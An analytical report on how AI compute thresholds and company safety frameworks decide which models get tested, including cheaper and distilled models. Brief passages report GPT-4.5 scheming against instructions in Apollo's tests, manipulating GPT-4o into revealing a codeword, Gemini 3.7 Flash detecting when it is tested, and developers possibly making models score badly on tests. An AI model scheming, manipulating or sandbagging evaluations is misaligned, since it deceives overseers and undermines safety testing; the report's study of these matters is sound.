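Some training compute improves a model far more than the rest. OpenAI's o1-high was probably GPT-4o with additional training in reasoning, and it also reasoned for longer before each answer. It scored 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions where GPT-4o scored 48%. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training used less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, and that using the same amount for more pre-training would have made little difference. A count of total training operations gives an operation the same weight whether it was used for pre-training or reasoning training.

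This evidence also undermines Heim and Koessler's recommendation to count only pre-training compute. They reasoned in 2024 that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to training compute. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning added 20%, and Epoch AI reports that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. The EU and California were right to include later training, though counting it doesn't correct for its greater effect.

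Developers also use compute that the rules don't count, and distillation is the clearest case. The European Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher model. Suppose a company trains a 30-billion-parameter student on 5 trillion tokens that it generates privately with V4-Pro:

- Training the student takes 6 × 30 billion × 5 trillion = 9.0 × 10²³ FLOP.
- Generating the text takes 2 × 49 billion × 5 trillion = 4.9 × 10²³ FLOP.
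- The total that counts is about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the EU threshold.
- Adding the teacher's main training run would bring it to about 1.1 × 10²⁵, just above.

If the company kept only one in ten of the samples, it would still have to count the compute used to generate the discarded ones, and the total would rise to 5.8 × 10²⁴. If it used a public collection of synthetic text, it wouldn't have to count the compute used to generate it. The Commission excludes this compute because developers may be unable to tell such text from other public data.

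The exclusion matters because distillation is common. Meta, for example, trained the small and mid-sized Llama 4 models with help from a larger one called Behemoth. But if the teacher's compute counted in full, any student of a model above the threshold would also be above it, even a tiny one that could barely hold a conversation. A student's danger depends on how much it learned, and finding that out requires a capability test.

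The third problem is that a model can become much more capable after training, with no increase in its training compute, if it is given a larger inference budget or tools such as web search and a coding environment. The EU code partly addresses this by suggesting inference compute and new tools as trigger points. But this applies only to models whose providers already have safety duties, so it does not cover a small model that becomes capable through many attempts that each use little compute.

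Epoch AI still sees value in regulating by compute, because companies can plan the figure, auditors can check it and everyone can compare it. It also expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing where developers spend the most. If better pre-training methods were the only change, it says, regulators could simply update the threshold from time to time. But the training process itself is changing, and nobody knows how much each new use of compute adds to capability.

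### Why lowering the threshold catches harmless models

The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, in light of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". It doesn't specify whether to raise or lower it. To keep the threshold at a fixed level of capability, the Commission would have to lower it as efficiency improves.

The EU's threshold dates from 2023, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). If efficiency has improved threefold a year since then, the compute needed for the same capability has fallen 27-fold in three years, and the threshold should now be 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The European Commission's guidelines list the training compute of eight small models. One with 1.7 billion parameters took almost exactly that much, and another with 1 billion parameters took 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which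 would exceed the threshold. At Ho's best guess of tenfold a year, the threshold would be 10²² FLOP. All eight models would exceed that threshold, which would be a tenth of the level at which the Commission considers a model general-purpose.

Models this small are very unlikely to match the best models of 2023. Some took a lot of compute because their developers trained them for longer than is efficient to make them cheap to run. One model with only 600 million parameters was trained on 36 trillion tokens, more than V4-Pro was. Many developers also don't use the most efficient methods, so a threshold set for the best method also covers models trained with worse ones. And if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the largest gains appear only at large scale, applying the frontier's rate of progress to small models would set the threshold too low.

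Lowering the threshold would also give a small office many more models to oversee. Heim and Koessler found only one model that a company had officially reported above 10²⁵ FLOP by July 2024, plus a few that outsiders estimated to be above it. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted 33 from 12 developers, Rijo reports. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU code expected hundreds within a few years, according to a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had written it for 5 to 15 providers, and they wanted the AI safety unit to have 100 staff.

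The political pressure has been to raise the EU's threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher one to reduce the burden on their own companies. In April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to any change, though tens of models were about to exceed the threshold. Raising it to 10²⁶ would keep attention on the largest training runs, but GPT-5 might then fall below it, and followers such as V4-Pro would have only a tenth of the training compute needed for the presumption to apply.

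Heim and Koessler recognise that gains in algorithmic efficiency support both lowering and raising the compute threshold. A lower threshold makes sense because the same amount of compute produces a more capable model, while a higher one makes sense because more developers can afford to cross any given threshold. Better hardware supports only raising the threshold, because it makes each operation cheaper without increasing how much that operation adds to capability.

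The Commission could avoid the choice by keeping the current compute threshold and running quick capability tests on the best-scoring models below it. It can already add benchmarks to the criteria and designate individual models. The code's chairs suggested thresholds that depend on capability, and Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability tests or user numbers. Screening would cover Kimi K2.5 without covering every model of its size. But it would work only after training, and developers could try to make their models score badly on the tests.

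## How do AI companies define frontier models and decide when to test them?

Where no law requires a test, developers follow their own safety frameworks, which are published policies for handling severe risks. Under these frameworks, developers test a model mainly because it is more capable than earlier ones. OpenAI once planned new evaluations after a twofold increase in effective compute, Anthropic after a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind after a sixfold increase. Effective compute measures performance and does not account for cost. By 2026 all three had replaced these multiples with regular reviews and their own judgement. None of their rules would require retesting a model only because it had become cheaper, although cost is a minor factor in some of them.

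The wording of company safety frameworks also matters outside the companies. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that such frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

### A label that moves with the best models

Most definitions of a "frontier" model depend on how it compares with other models. When Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, they used the term for models that exceed the most advanced existing ones. Read strictly, this definition includes a new model only if it surpasses every earlier one.

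In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The commitments define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The signatories promised to assess the risks of such models before deploying them and, as appropriate, before and during training. They included Zhipu (now Z.ai), which makes the open-weight GLM models, but not DeepSeek or Moonshot.

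The Frontier Model Forum has since adopted a looser definition, which it uses to decide which companies can join. Under this definition, a general-purpose model is frontier if it outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months, on either ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities.

Under both newer definitions, a model can stop counting as frontier even though its capabilities haven't changed. Suppose a company releases model A, the best in the world, in January 2026, and a rival releases model B, which is clearly better, in April. In May 2027, a small developer releases model C, which is as capable as A and costs a tenth as much to run.

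| Model | Frontier under the Seoul wording? | Frontier under the 12-month rule? |
|---|---|---|
| A, released January 2026 | Until April 2026, when B comes out | Until April 2027, when B has been out for 12 months |
| B, released April 2026 | Until a better model comes out | Until a better model has been out for 12 months |
| C, released May 2027 | Never | Never, because B has already been out for 13 months |

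If model A could help a novice make a known weapon in January 2026, it can still do so in May 2027, and so can model C. More people can afford C, but it is the only one of the three models that never counts as frontier.

The 12-month rule still covers most of the top models behind the frontier, since it includes any new model less than about a year behind the best. The best open-weight models have recently trailed by well under a year. The Seoul wording could exclude these same models, because the commitments don't specify how closely a model has to "match" the leaders.

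Companies use the term "frontier model" in different ways. Meta's 2025 framework follows the Seoul definition almost word for word. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers every frontier model the company plans to release, but explains the term only by example, naming its o1 and o3 models. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which covers the company's legal duties, takes its scope from California and EU law and therefore depends on compute thresholds. A very efficient OpenAI model could fall outside the *Frontier Governance Framework* and still be covered by the *Preparedness Framework*.

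Companies tie capability thresholds to fixed dates, so the thresholds don't drift in this way. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. For novel biological weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A model that crosses either threshold stays above it, however good later models are. But the choice of which models to check does drift, so a dangerous model can be above a threshold without anyone being required to check it.

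OpenAI has used a fixed reference point for at least one safeguard. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model "of Sol capability or higher". Sol is the top version of GPT-5.6. A model that matched Sol two years later at a tenth of the cost would still need monitoring. But the rule covers only work inside OpenAI and doesn't require dangerous-capability evaluations.

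### What effective compute measures

Version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic adopted in May 2025, defines effective compute most precisely. A *K*-fold increase in effective compute is an improvement in performance, on relevant tasks, equal to what the developer would get by training the baseline model with *K* times as much compute.

Suppose that *P(C)* is the performance that the baseline method reaches with *C* operations of training compute, and that the baseline model used *C₀*. To find the effective compute of a new model, the developer looks for the amount *C\** at which the baseline method would perform equally well:

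P(C\*) = performance of the new model

K = C\* / C₀

If the baseline model took 10²⁵ FLOP, and the old method would need 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the new model, *K* is 4. The calculation doesn't include the compute the new model actually used, so *K* is the same whether the developer used four times as much compute with the old method or the same amount with a method four times as efficient.

A developer can spend an efficiency gain on higher capability, on lower cost, or on some of each. If its methods have become *e* times as efficient and it uses *s* times the baseline's compute, then roughly:

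K = e × s

This assumes that the gain is the same at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest is often false. With a fourfold gain and a baseline of 10²⁵ FLOP, the choices look like this:

| How the developer uses a fourfold gain | Training compute | Rise in effective compute (*K*) | Does a 4x trigger fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on capability | 10²⁵ FLOP | 4 | Yes |
| Half the compute, better performance | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | No |
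| All on lower cost | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1 | No |

In the last row, training costs a quarter as much, but the trigger registers no change. It also registers none when a provider only makes a model cheaper to serve. The weights and performance are the same, so *K* stays at 1 whether the price falls by 8% or 80%. Effective compute measures the performance effect of an efficiency gain but not the access effect. That is reasonable for a trigger meant to find new capabilities, but a rule stated in effective compute is not a rule about efficiency, even though companies use efficiency to calculate it.

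Anthropic's 2025 policy also contained a rule that would have covered an efficient copy of a dangerous model. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic yet had in place, the company promised not to train another model with "comparable or greater capabilities", which it defined as 1x or more in effective compute. A model that matches the dangerous one with less compute has a *K* of exactly 1, so this pause would have applied to it. The 4x rule did not cover such a model because it required an improvement.

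Effective compute is hard to measure. Anthropic planned to track it during pretraining on a weighted mix of datasets, such as coding and science, but called the method an open research question and said it might switch to a different metric. Gundlach and colleagues showed that the estimate also depends on the choice of baseline. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate, because they would need the company's own scaling data.

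A measurement taken during pretraining also leaves out the gains from later fine-tuning and similar enhancements. According to estimates cited by Heim and Koessler, these gains can exceed those from a 4x increase in training compute. Anthropic had no metric for these gains, so it used the number of months elapsed instead.

### How long each trigger takes to fire

If effective compute grows by a factor of *G* each year, a trigger set at *K* fires after:

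t = ln(K) / ln(G)

If efficiency triples each year and a developer uses all of the gain to increase capability while also tripling its compute, effective compute grows ninefold a year. Anthropic uses the same figures to illustrate a normal pace of progress in version 3.4 of its policy, from July 2026, and says that double that pace would mean a rise of about 81-fold in a year. The table also includes Ho's best guess that efficiency improves tenfold a year.

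| What grows each year | Growth in effective compute (*G*) | Months to 2x (OpenAI, 2023) | Months to 4x (Anthropic, 2023–2025) | Months to 6x (Google DeepMind, 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency 3x, compute unchanged | 3 | 7.6 | 15.1 | 19.6 |
| Efficiency 3x, compute 3x | 9 | 3.8 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| Efficiency 10x, compute unchanged | 10 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 9.3 |
| Efficiency 10x, compute 3x | 30 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6.3 |
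| Double the pace of the second row | 81 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

At a threefold rate, then, efficiency alone would have triggered a full assessment at Anthropic after about 15 months. That holds only if the developer puts the whole gain into capability. If it puts in a share *x*, measured on a logarithmic scale, effective compute grows by *gˣ* a year, where *g* is the yearly efficiency gain, and the wait becomes:

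t = ln(K) / (x × ln(g))

With *g* = 3 and half the gain going into capability, a company reaches the 4x trigger in about 30 months. As that share, *x*, approaches zero, the wait grows without limit, so a company that only makes the same model cheaper every year never reaches it.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both tied testing to increases in effective compute and to time, and the time limit would usually have come first. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a full assessment after a 4x rise in effective compute or six months' worth of fine-tuning and elicitation gains, whichever came sooner. The 4x rise comes sooner only if effective compute grows more than 16-fold a year (4²). Under the company's original three-month interval, it would have had to grow more than 256-fold a year (4⁴). Google DeepMind aimed in 2024 to test after a 6x rise or three months of fine-tuning progress, so the equivalent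 threshold is almost 1,300-fold a year (6⁴).

So dropping the multiples probably made little difference to how often these two companies normally tested. The multiples were more useful as protection against a sudden jump between scheduled rounds, because they gave staff a number that was harder to dispute than a judgement. OpenAI had no rule requiring evaluations at set intervals alongside its 2x trigger, which was also the most sensitive of the three.

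### Anthropic's move from multiples to reports

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, set the three-month interval between tests. The company missed it once, by three days, and says the delay let its teams improve their elicitation (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024, it lengthened the interval to six months after finding that the shorter one led teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and better methods. Adding triggers therefore leaves less time for this work, even when each added test seems manageable, because the same specialists run all of them.

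The 2024 revision also dropped a 6x safety buffer, which is different from Google DeepMind's 6x trigger. Anthropic had meant to design its tests to give warning while a model was still well short of a dangerous level, but it admitted that its techniques couldn't predict such a margin with confidence.

Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic tested models in two stages. Staff first ran a preliminary assessment, on new or existing models as needed, to see whether the model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. If so, the company aimed to finish a comprehensive assessment within about a month; otherwise, it required no further testing. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment at any time.

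Each model was compared with the last one *tested*, not the last one released, so small gains accumulated. Three releases that each multiplied effective compute by 1.6 would exceed the 4x limit, since 1.6³ is about 4.1. Repeated cuts in cost would never reach the limit, however, because any number of *K* values of 1 still multiply to 1.

Cost did matter within the comprehensive assessment. Anthropic had to show that researchers with resources similar to a realistic attacker's couldn't get dangerous help from the model. As inference gets cheaper, a realistic attacker can afford more attempts and longer runs, so the testers' budget should rise. But the policy didn't require Anthropic to reopen a finished assessment when prices fell. The company would have noticed the change at the next scheduled assessment, unless the officer asked for one sooner.

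Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the latest version (3.4, in effect since 8 July) has no effective-compute trigger. Instead, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers every publicly deployed model and some internal ones, and describes capability evaluations, safeguards and the remaining risk. Between reports, the company must publish a separate analysis when it deploys a model it judges "significantly more capable" than all the models whose main risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

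This arrangement covers cheap models better in one respect, because a model stays in the reports for as long as Anthropic deploys it, even if it falls behind the frontier. The reports assess absolute risk, and the company has to include any other factor material to its analysis, which could be a large fall in price.

The trigger between reports is weaker. It has no numerical threshold, and Anthropic now compares new models with the strongest ones it has analysed. Once it has published an analysis of its top model, a mid-range model will almost never qualify, even if it is far more capable than the mid-range model it replaces.

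Anthropic can also analyse similar models as a group, so covering every model doesn't require examining each one closely. The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has nearly 60 pages before its appendix. About one of those pages covers models other than Mythos 5 and "Model 2", which is identified only by that name. One page may be enough for misalignment, where a weaker model should usually be less of a threat than the strongest one. Such brief coverage would be harder to defend for biological misuse if a cheaper model were above the same threshold and had many more users.

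Version 3.4 does let a drop in cost alone move a model over one threshold. Anthropic's models would meet the threshold for automated research if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers "at competitive costs", which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. A model that could do all their work at eight times the cost of the staff would be below the threshold. If better serving software halved the cost of running it, the model would cost four times as much as the staff and would meet the threshold with the same weights. Anthropic would then have to obtain an outside review of any risk report that covered the model and had significant redactions.

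Cost is included here because automated research speeds up progress only if a company can afford to run it on a large scale. The weapons thresholds depend on what help a model could give, regardless of how many people could pay for it.

### OpenAI's rules for updates and smaller models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) promised evaluations as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever there was a ">2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough". The breakthrough clause is the closest any of these frameworks has come to an efficiency trigger. A new method that cut training compute tenfold would arguably have qualified, even if OpenAI had so far used it only to save money. But the evaluations were still meant to catch changes in capability, and OpenAI never defined "major".

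In the beta framework, OpenAI also considered price in one risk category, persuasion. It described an access effect, observing that models could make all content up to their level of ability almost free to produce, and compared a medium-risk model to a large, very cheap workforce of moderate skill.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed both the compute multiple and the mention of breakthroughs as a trigger from the second version of its framework, whose list of changes doesn't mention their removal. OpenAI also moved persuasion out of the framework, saying the risk didn't fit its definition of severe harm and called for wider solutions. The company did say that advances in reasoning could now produce new capabilities with less training, so it was releasing better models more often and needed tests that could keep pace.

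Under the current rule, OpenAI must apply the framework when it releases or changes a model that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing safeguards report already deals with the risks. OpenAI gives four kinds of example:

- every frontier model it plans to release externally
- any agent system that substantially advances the capability frontier, including important ones used only inside the company
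- a significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding major features, if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply
- an incremental update or distilled model with an unexpectedly significant increase in capability

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases. OpenAI runs automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, on every covered model. If the group needs more evidence, it can recommend "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or red-teaming by human experts.

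According to a footnote, OpenAI will ordinarily add no safety measures for distilled, fine-tuned or quantized versions of a model that didn't reach the High threshold, unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. For quantization, this fits the evidence that compressed copies rarely gain abilities. It is riskier for fine-tuning and distillation, which can add them. The exception applies only if OpenAI has reason to suspect a gain, and it may have no such reason without running at least a quick test.

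The footnote doesn't cover versions of a model that *did* reach High. Those fall under the general rule, which depends on whether the original model's safeguards report still addresses the risks. The report may well apply if OpenAI serves a distilled model behind the same monitoring and access controls, but it may not if the distilled model is deployed without them. This case has become more important as OpenAI's models have improved. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company decided in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached Critical, the level above High, in cybersecurity.

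OpenAI's examples of significant changes in deployment all concern what people can do with a model, not what they pay for it. To count as a significant change, a price cut would have to make one of the existing reports out of date. That is possible in principle, because OpenAI's tests are supposed to approximate the full capability that the attacker in its threat model could extract. If the testers assumed an attacker with a budget of $1,000, a tenfold price cut would let that attacker buy ten times as many tokens. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound and says it will reassess its evaluations as techniques improve, but it has not set a date or a size of change that would require it to do so.

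OpenAI does consider cost earlier, when it chooses which risks to track. One criterion is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it at that scale or for that cost without frontier AI. Under this criterion, making an existing harm much cheaper can create a new risk. OpenAI applies the criterion to whole categories of risk, and doesn't apply it again when a particular model gets cheaper.

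OpenAI's framework treats other developers catching up mainly as a possible reason to relax safeguards. If a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the release happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's. Efficiency gains make such releases more likely, so the spread of a capability could lead to weaker safeguards on OpenAI's models.

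The *Frontier Governance Framework* adds a schedule for models that the law covers. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the safety report on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code. A model that had become ten times cheaper without a material change in capabilities could therefore go without an update.

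Two other clauses are broader. For models under EU law, OpenAI will update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example because the way people use the model has materially increased the risk. It may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe a model's "risk profile" has materially changed. A sharp rise in use after a price cut could satisfy either clause. But the lighter tests are optional, and OpenAI decides what counts as material.

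*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical comparison of the two versions, found the 2025 structure more sensible but said the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure the company has to be. The testing rules have a similar weakness because the words "plausible", "significant" and "unexpectedly" let OpenAI decide either way, whereas anyone with the company's data could have checked whether effective compute had doubled. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework again to cover safeguards during training, but it still applied the 2025 thresholds when it classified Astra the following month.

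### Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024 set the highest multiple, 6x, alongside its three-month rule. To cover the gap between rounds of testing, the company planned "early warning" tests that would raise an alert before a model reached a dangerous level. The second version, in February 2025, dropped the figures and committed the company to regularly evaluating its most powerful models. The third, in September 2025, calls for a risk assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, and another for later versions that have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

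The other large American developers published their frameworks in 2025: Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*. None uses a multiple of effective compute. The table gives the 2025 versions.

| Company | Which models does it test? | When does it test or test again? | Would lower cost alone count? |
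|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | New frontier models before external release | When a later version has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | No |
| Meta | Models that match or exceed the most advanced ones | During development, when a model does better than expected from similar models or shows abilities that a threat scenario depends on | No |
| Amazon | New frontier models, during training and before deployment | Before a major update that could meaningfully enhance a deployed model's capabilities | No |
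| Microsoft | Models that it is optimising for frontier capabilities or expects to have them | During and after pretraining, before deployment, and at least every six months | No, but the six-month check would happen anyway |
| xAI | Its Grok models | Before deployment, against limits such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests | No |

Microsoft's schedule is the most useful of these for dealing with efficiency gains. It starts with a quick check on general benchmarks, and only models that show frontier capabilities get deeper tests. The company repeats the check every six months, even if a model's weights haven't changed, to account for progress in fine-tuning and tools. The repeat check could reveal abilities that were too expensive to bring out the first time, but only if testers raise their token budget as inference gets cheaper. And because the check looks for *frontier*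 capabilities, an older model that is still dangerous could miss out on deeper tests.

xAI's limit on answering restricted requests measures behaviour and not peak capability. That makes it the one criterion in the table that could detect the loss of refusals that sometimes follows 4-bit quantization or pruning, provided that xAI applies it to the compressed model it actually serves. Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon would test such a model again only if they expected it to be more capable, and compression seldom gives them a reason to. Microsoft's six-month check would happen regardless, but it looks for frontier capabilities, not for lost refusals.

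## What testing have cheaper and smaller models received?

Companies usually run automated safety tests on the cheaper or smaller models they release, but for dangerous capabilities they often rely on results from a larger or earlier model. They usually reason that the new model is no more capable, and a later full evaluation supported this for two of Google's small models. This reasoning doesn't work for behaviour, because models from one company can differ widely in how often they cheat.

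### GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a research preview in February 2025. In the first version of the system card, OpenAI (2025) wrote that GPT-4.5 "is not a frontier model". In the same sentence, it called GPT-4.5 its largest language model and claimed that it improved on GPT-4's computational efficiency more than tenfold. This card became public before the launch post. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* notes that the updated card in that post no longer had the line, so the label apparently lasted only hours.

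OpenAI didn't define "computational efficiency", but it more likely meant efficiency in training than in use, because GPT-4.5 had a high price. It launched at $75 per million input tokens, 2.5 times the original GPT-4's price and 30 times GPT-4o's. An outside estimate by Interconnects put GPT-4.5's training compute at about ten times GPT-4's. If its methods were also ten times as efficient, its effective compute was roughly 100 times GPT-4's, while OpenAI's trigger at the time was 2x. Both factors are rough, and models released in between account for part of the rise, but a model can evidently far exceed an effective-compute trigger without counting as frontier.

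OpenAI gave GPT-4.5 the label because it scored below the company's reasoning models on most dangerous-capability tests. Interconnects disagreed, pointing out that it was the largest model yet available to the public.

GPT-4.5 received nearly as much testing as it would have without the label. OpenAI ran automated dangerous-capability evaluations throughout training, on early post-trained versions and on the launched model. Two outside groups, Apollo Research and METR, also tested it. Apollo tested whether the model would scheme against its instructions, and found that it did so less than o1 but more than GPT-4o. METR had access to an earlier version for seven days and estimated that GPT-4.5 could complete tasks of about 30 minutes with 50% reliability. OpenAI cut back mainly on human red-teaming, reusing hard prompts from its work on earlier models instead of commissioning new attacks.

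| Risk category | What OpenAI found | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | With 12 attempts at each hacking challenge, it solved 53% at high-school level, 16% at college level and 2% at professional level | Low |
| Chemical and biological | It could help experts plan to reproduce a known threat, and scored 56% on virology troubleshooting, where people averaged 40% | Medium |
| Persuasion | It tricked GPT-4o into saying a secret codeword in 72% of games, the best result of any model tested | Medium |
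| Autonomy | It scored 40% on tasks such as setting up other AI models, 38 points below OpenAI's research agent | Low |

GPT-4.5 was behind OpenAI's reasoning models overall but ahead of them in persuasion, one of the four categories tested. A developer that used overall ability to decide whether to test would have missed this result, which is the best argument for having run the tests.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 with the same label and no system card. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Shaokyi Amdo as saying that it "is not a frontier model, so there won't be a separate system card". Fortune reported the same explanation.

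GPT-4.1 did better than some of OpenAI's existing models, particularly at programming. Researchers accused OpenAI of lowering its transparency standards, according to *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*. OpenAI replied that GPT-4.1 added no new modalities (types of input or output, such as sound) or ways of interacting with a model, and that it didn't surpass o3, OpenAI's strongest reasoning model.

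This reply addresses peak capability but not access. When OpenAI added the GPT-4.1 family to ChatGPT in May, it gave the smallest new version there, GPT-4.1 mini, to both free and paying users. OpenAI may have tested the models, but outsiders couldn't check without a report. It had published a detailed system card for GPT-4.5 two months earlier, even though it also called that model "not frontier", so the label alone didn't determine what OpenAI published.

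### Small and fast models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

OpenAI has often assessed a small model together with a larger one. Its *o3 and o4-mini system card* (April 2025) covers a reasoning model and its cheaper companion. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the dangerous-capability results and decided that neither model reached the High threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers a voice model and a mini version that became the default for free users.

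Model updates can receive less testing. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1 Instant and GPT‑5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) supplements the GPT-5 system card and describes the safeguards as largely the same as GPT-5's.

OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a fast coding model from February 2026, is a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI ran baseline tests on Spark, including cyber tests, and concluded that it had no plausible chance of reaching High in cybersecurity or biology. This short testing gave OpenAI a stronger basis for rating Spark lower than the larger model than size alone would have.

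Anthropic also tested Claude Haiku 4.5, the small, cheap model it released in October 2025. The tests found only a limited risk that Haiku would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so Anthropic released it under lighter safeguards than it required for the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. Haiku also showed misaligned behaviour less often than either larger model in an automated assessment. If Anthropic had applied the larger models' results to Haiku, it would have overestimated both the weapons risk and the rate of misaligned behaviour.

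xAI's Grok 4 Fast comes closest to a pure efficiency release. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes it as an "efficiency-focused model" that reasons nearly as well as Grok 4 at much lower cost. Although xAI claimed no new peak capability, it tested Grok 4 Fast's safety-related behaviour before release, including its potential for abuse. The company also trained the model on examples of correct refusals and added filters for abusive inputs. Separate tests made sense because Grok 4's results couldn't show whether this training had worked on the new model.

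### Google's Flash models

Google DeepMind publishes a model card for each version of Flash, its line of fast, inexpensive models, so readers can follow how it handled five releases in a row. The company's framework sets "critical capability levels" for dangerous skills and lower "alert thresholds" that give early warning.

| Model | Released | Which model's results did Google rely on? | Extra dangerous-capability tests it described |
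|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | None |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Cybersecurity |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Cybersecurity |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | Its own | Full evaluation in every domain |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | None specified |

In the first case, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) gives the reason that Flash was "less capable" than Gemini 3 Pro, which hadn't reached any critical level. If Flash was less capable in the relevant skills, Pro's results set an upper limit on Flash's.

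By 2026 the small models were no longer clearly weaker. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) both give a different reason, that the new model had no meaningful new capabilities or material gains in the areas the framework covers. Both describe Gemini 3.1 Pro as Google's most generally capable model at the time. Yet 3.6 Flash outscored 3.1 Pro on all ten benchmark results Google published for both models. On long software projects, 3.6 Flash scored 49% and 3.1 Pro scored 12%.

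One of these benchmarks, MLE-Bench, is a set of machine-learning competitions. It bears directly on a risk that Google tracks, since Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists machine-learning research among the framework's domains. OpenAI had used it on GPT-4.5 to measure progress towards AI that improves itself. On MLE-Bench, 3.6 Flash scored 63.9%, compared with 42.6% for 3.1 Pro. Google didn't explain why this 21-point gain wasn't material.

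However, most of the ten results are for coding and office tasks, and 3.1 Pro may still have been ahead in scientific knowledge, which matters more for biology. For example, it scored 44.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 40.2% for 3.5 Flash. In August, Google also fully evaluated the next version, which was generally stronger than 3.6 Flash, and found that it reached no critical level either. Google was therefore probably right about the two earlier models, although it published little evidence for its judgement at the time.

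The full evaluation also found things that comparing general benchmarks would have missed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that, in tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, expert red-teamers got modestly more help from the model than from the web. Some obtained accurate, usable information for every stage of both scenarios tested. That put the model above the alert threshold, but Google judged it below the critical level because average scores were modest and experts had to steer it towards some details. Google had mentioned only a cyber alert when it released 3.5 and 3.6 Flash. The change may be due to a more capable model, better elicitation or the new version of the framework that Google adopted in April.

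Gemini 3.7 Flash was also better than 3.1 Pro at recognising its own situation. It could detect when it was being tested, but it couldn't get around the test's restrictions.

Google released 3.8 Flash 20 days later and went back to relying on another model's results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) cites unspecified assessments that found no meaningful new capabilities in the framework's domains compared with 3.7 Flash. Google Cloud's customer documentation, *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, advertises "substantial gains" over 3.7 Flash in software engineering, agentic tasks and specialised reasoning. The two descriptions are compatible if the gains don't carry over to dangerous tasks. But 3.7 Flash had already passed the cyber alert threshold, and better software engineering could plausibly help with hacking. Google had cited earlier cyber alerts as its reason for extra tests of 3.5 and 3.6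 Flash, but it described no extra tests of 3.8 Flash.

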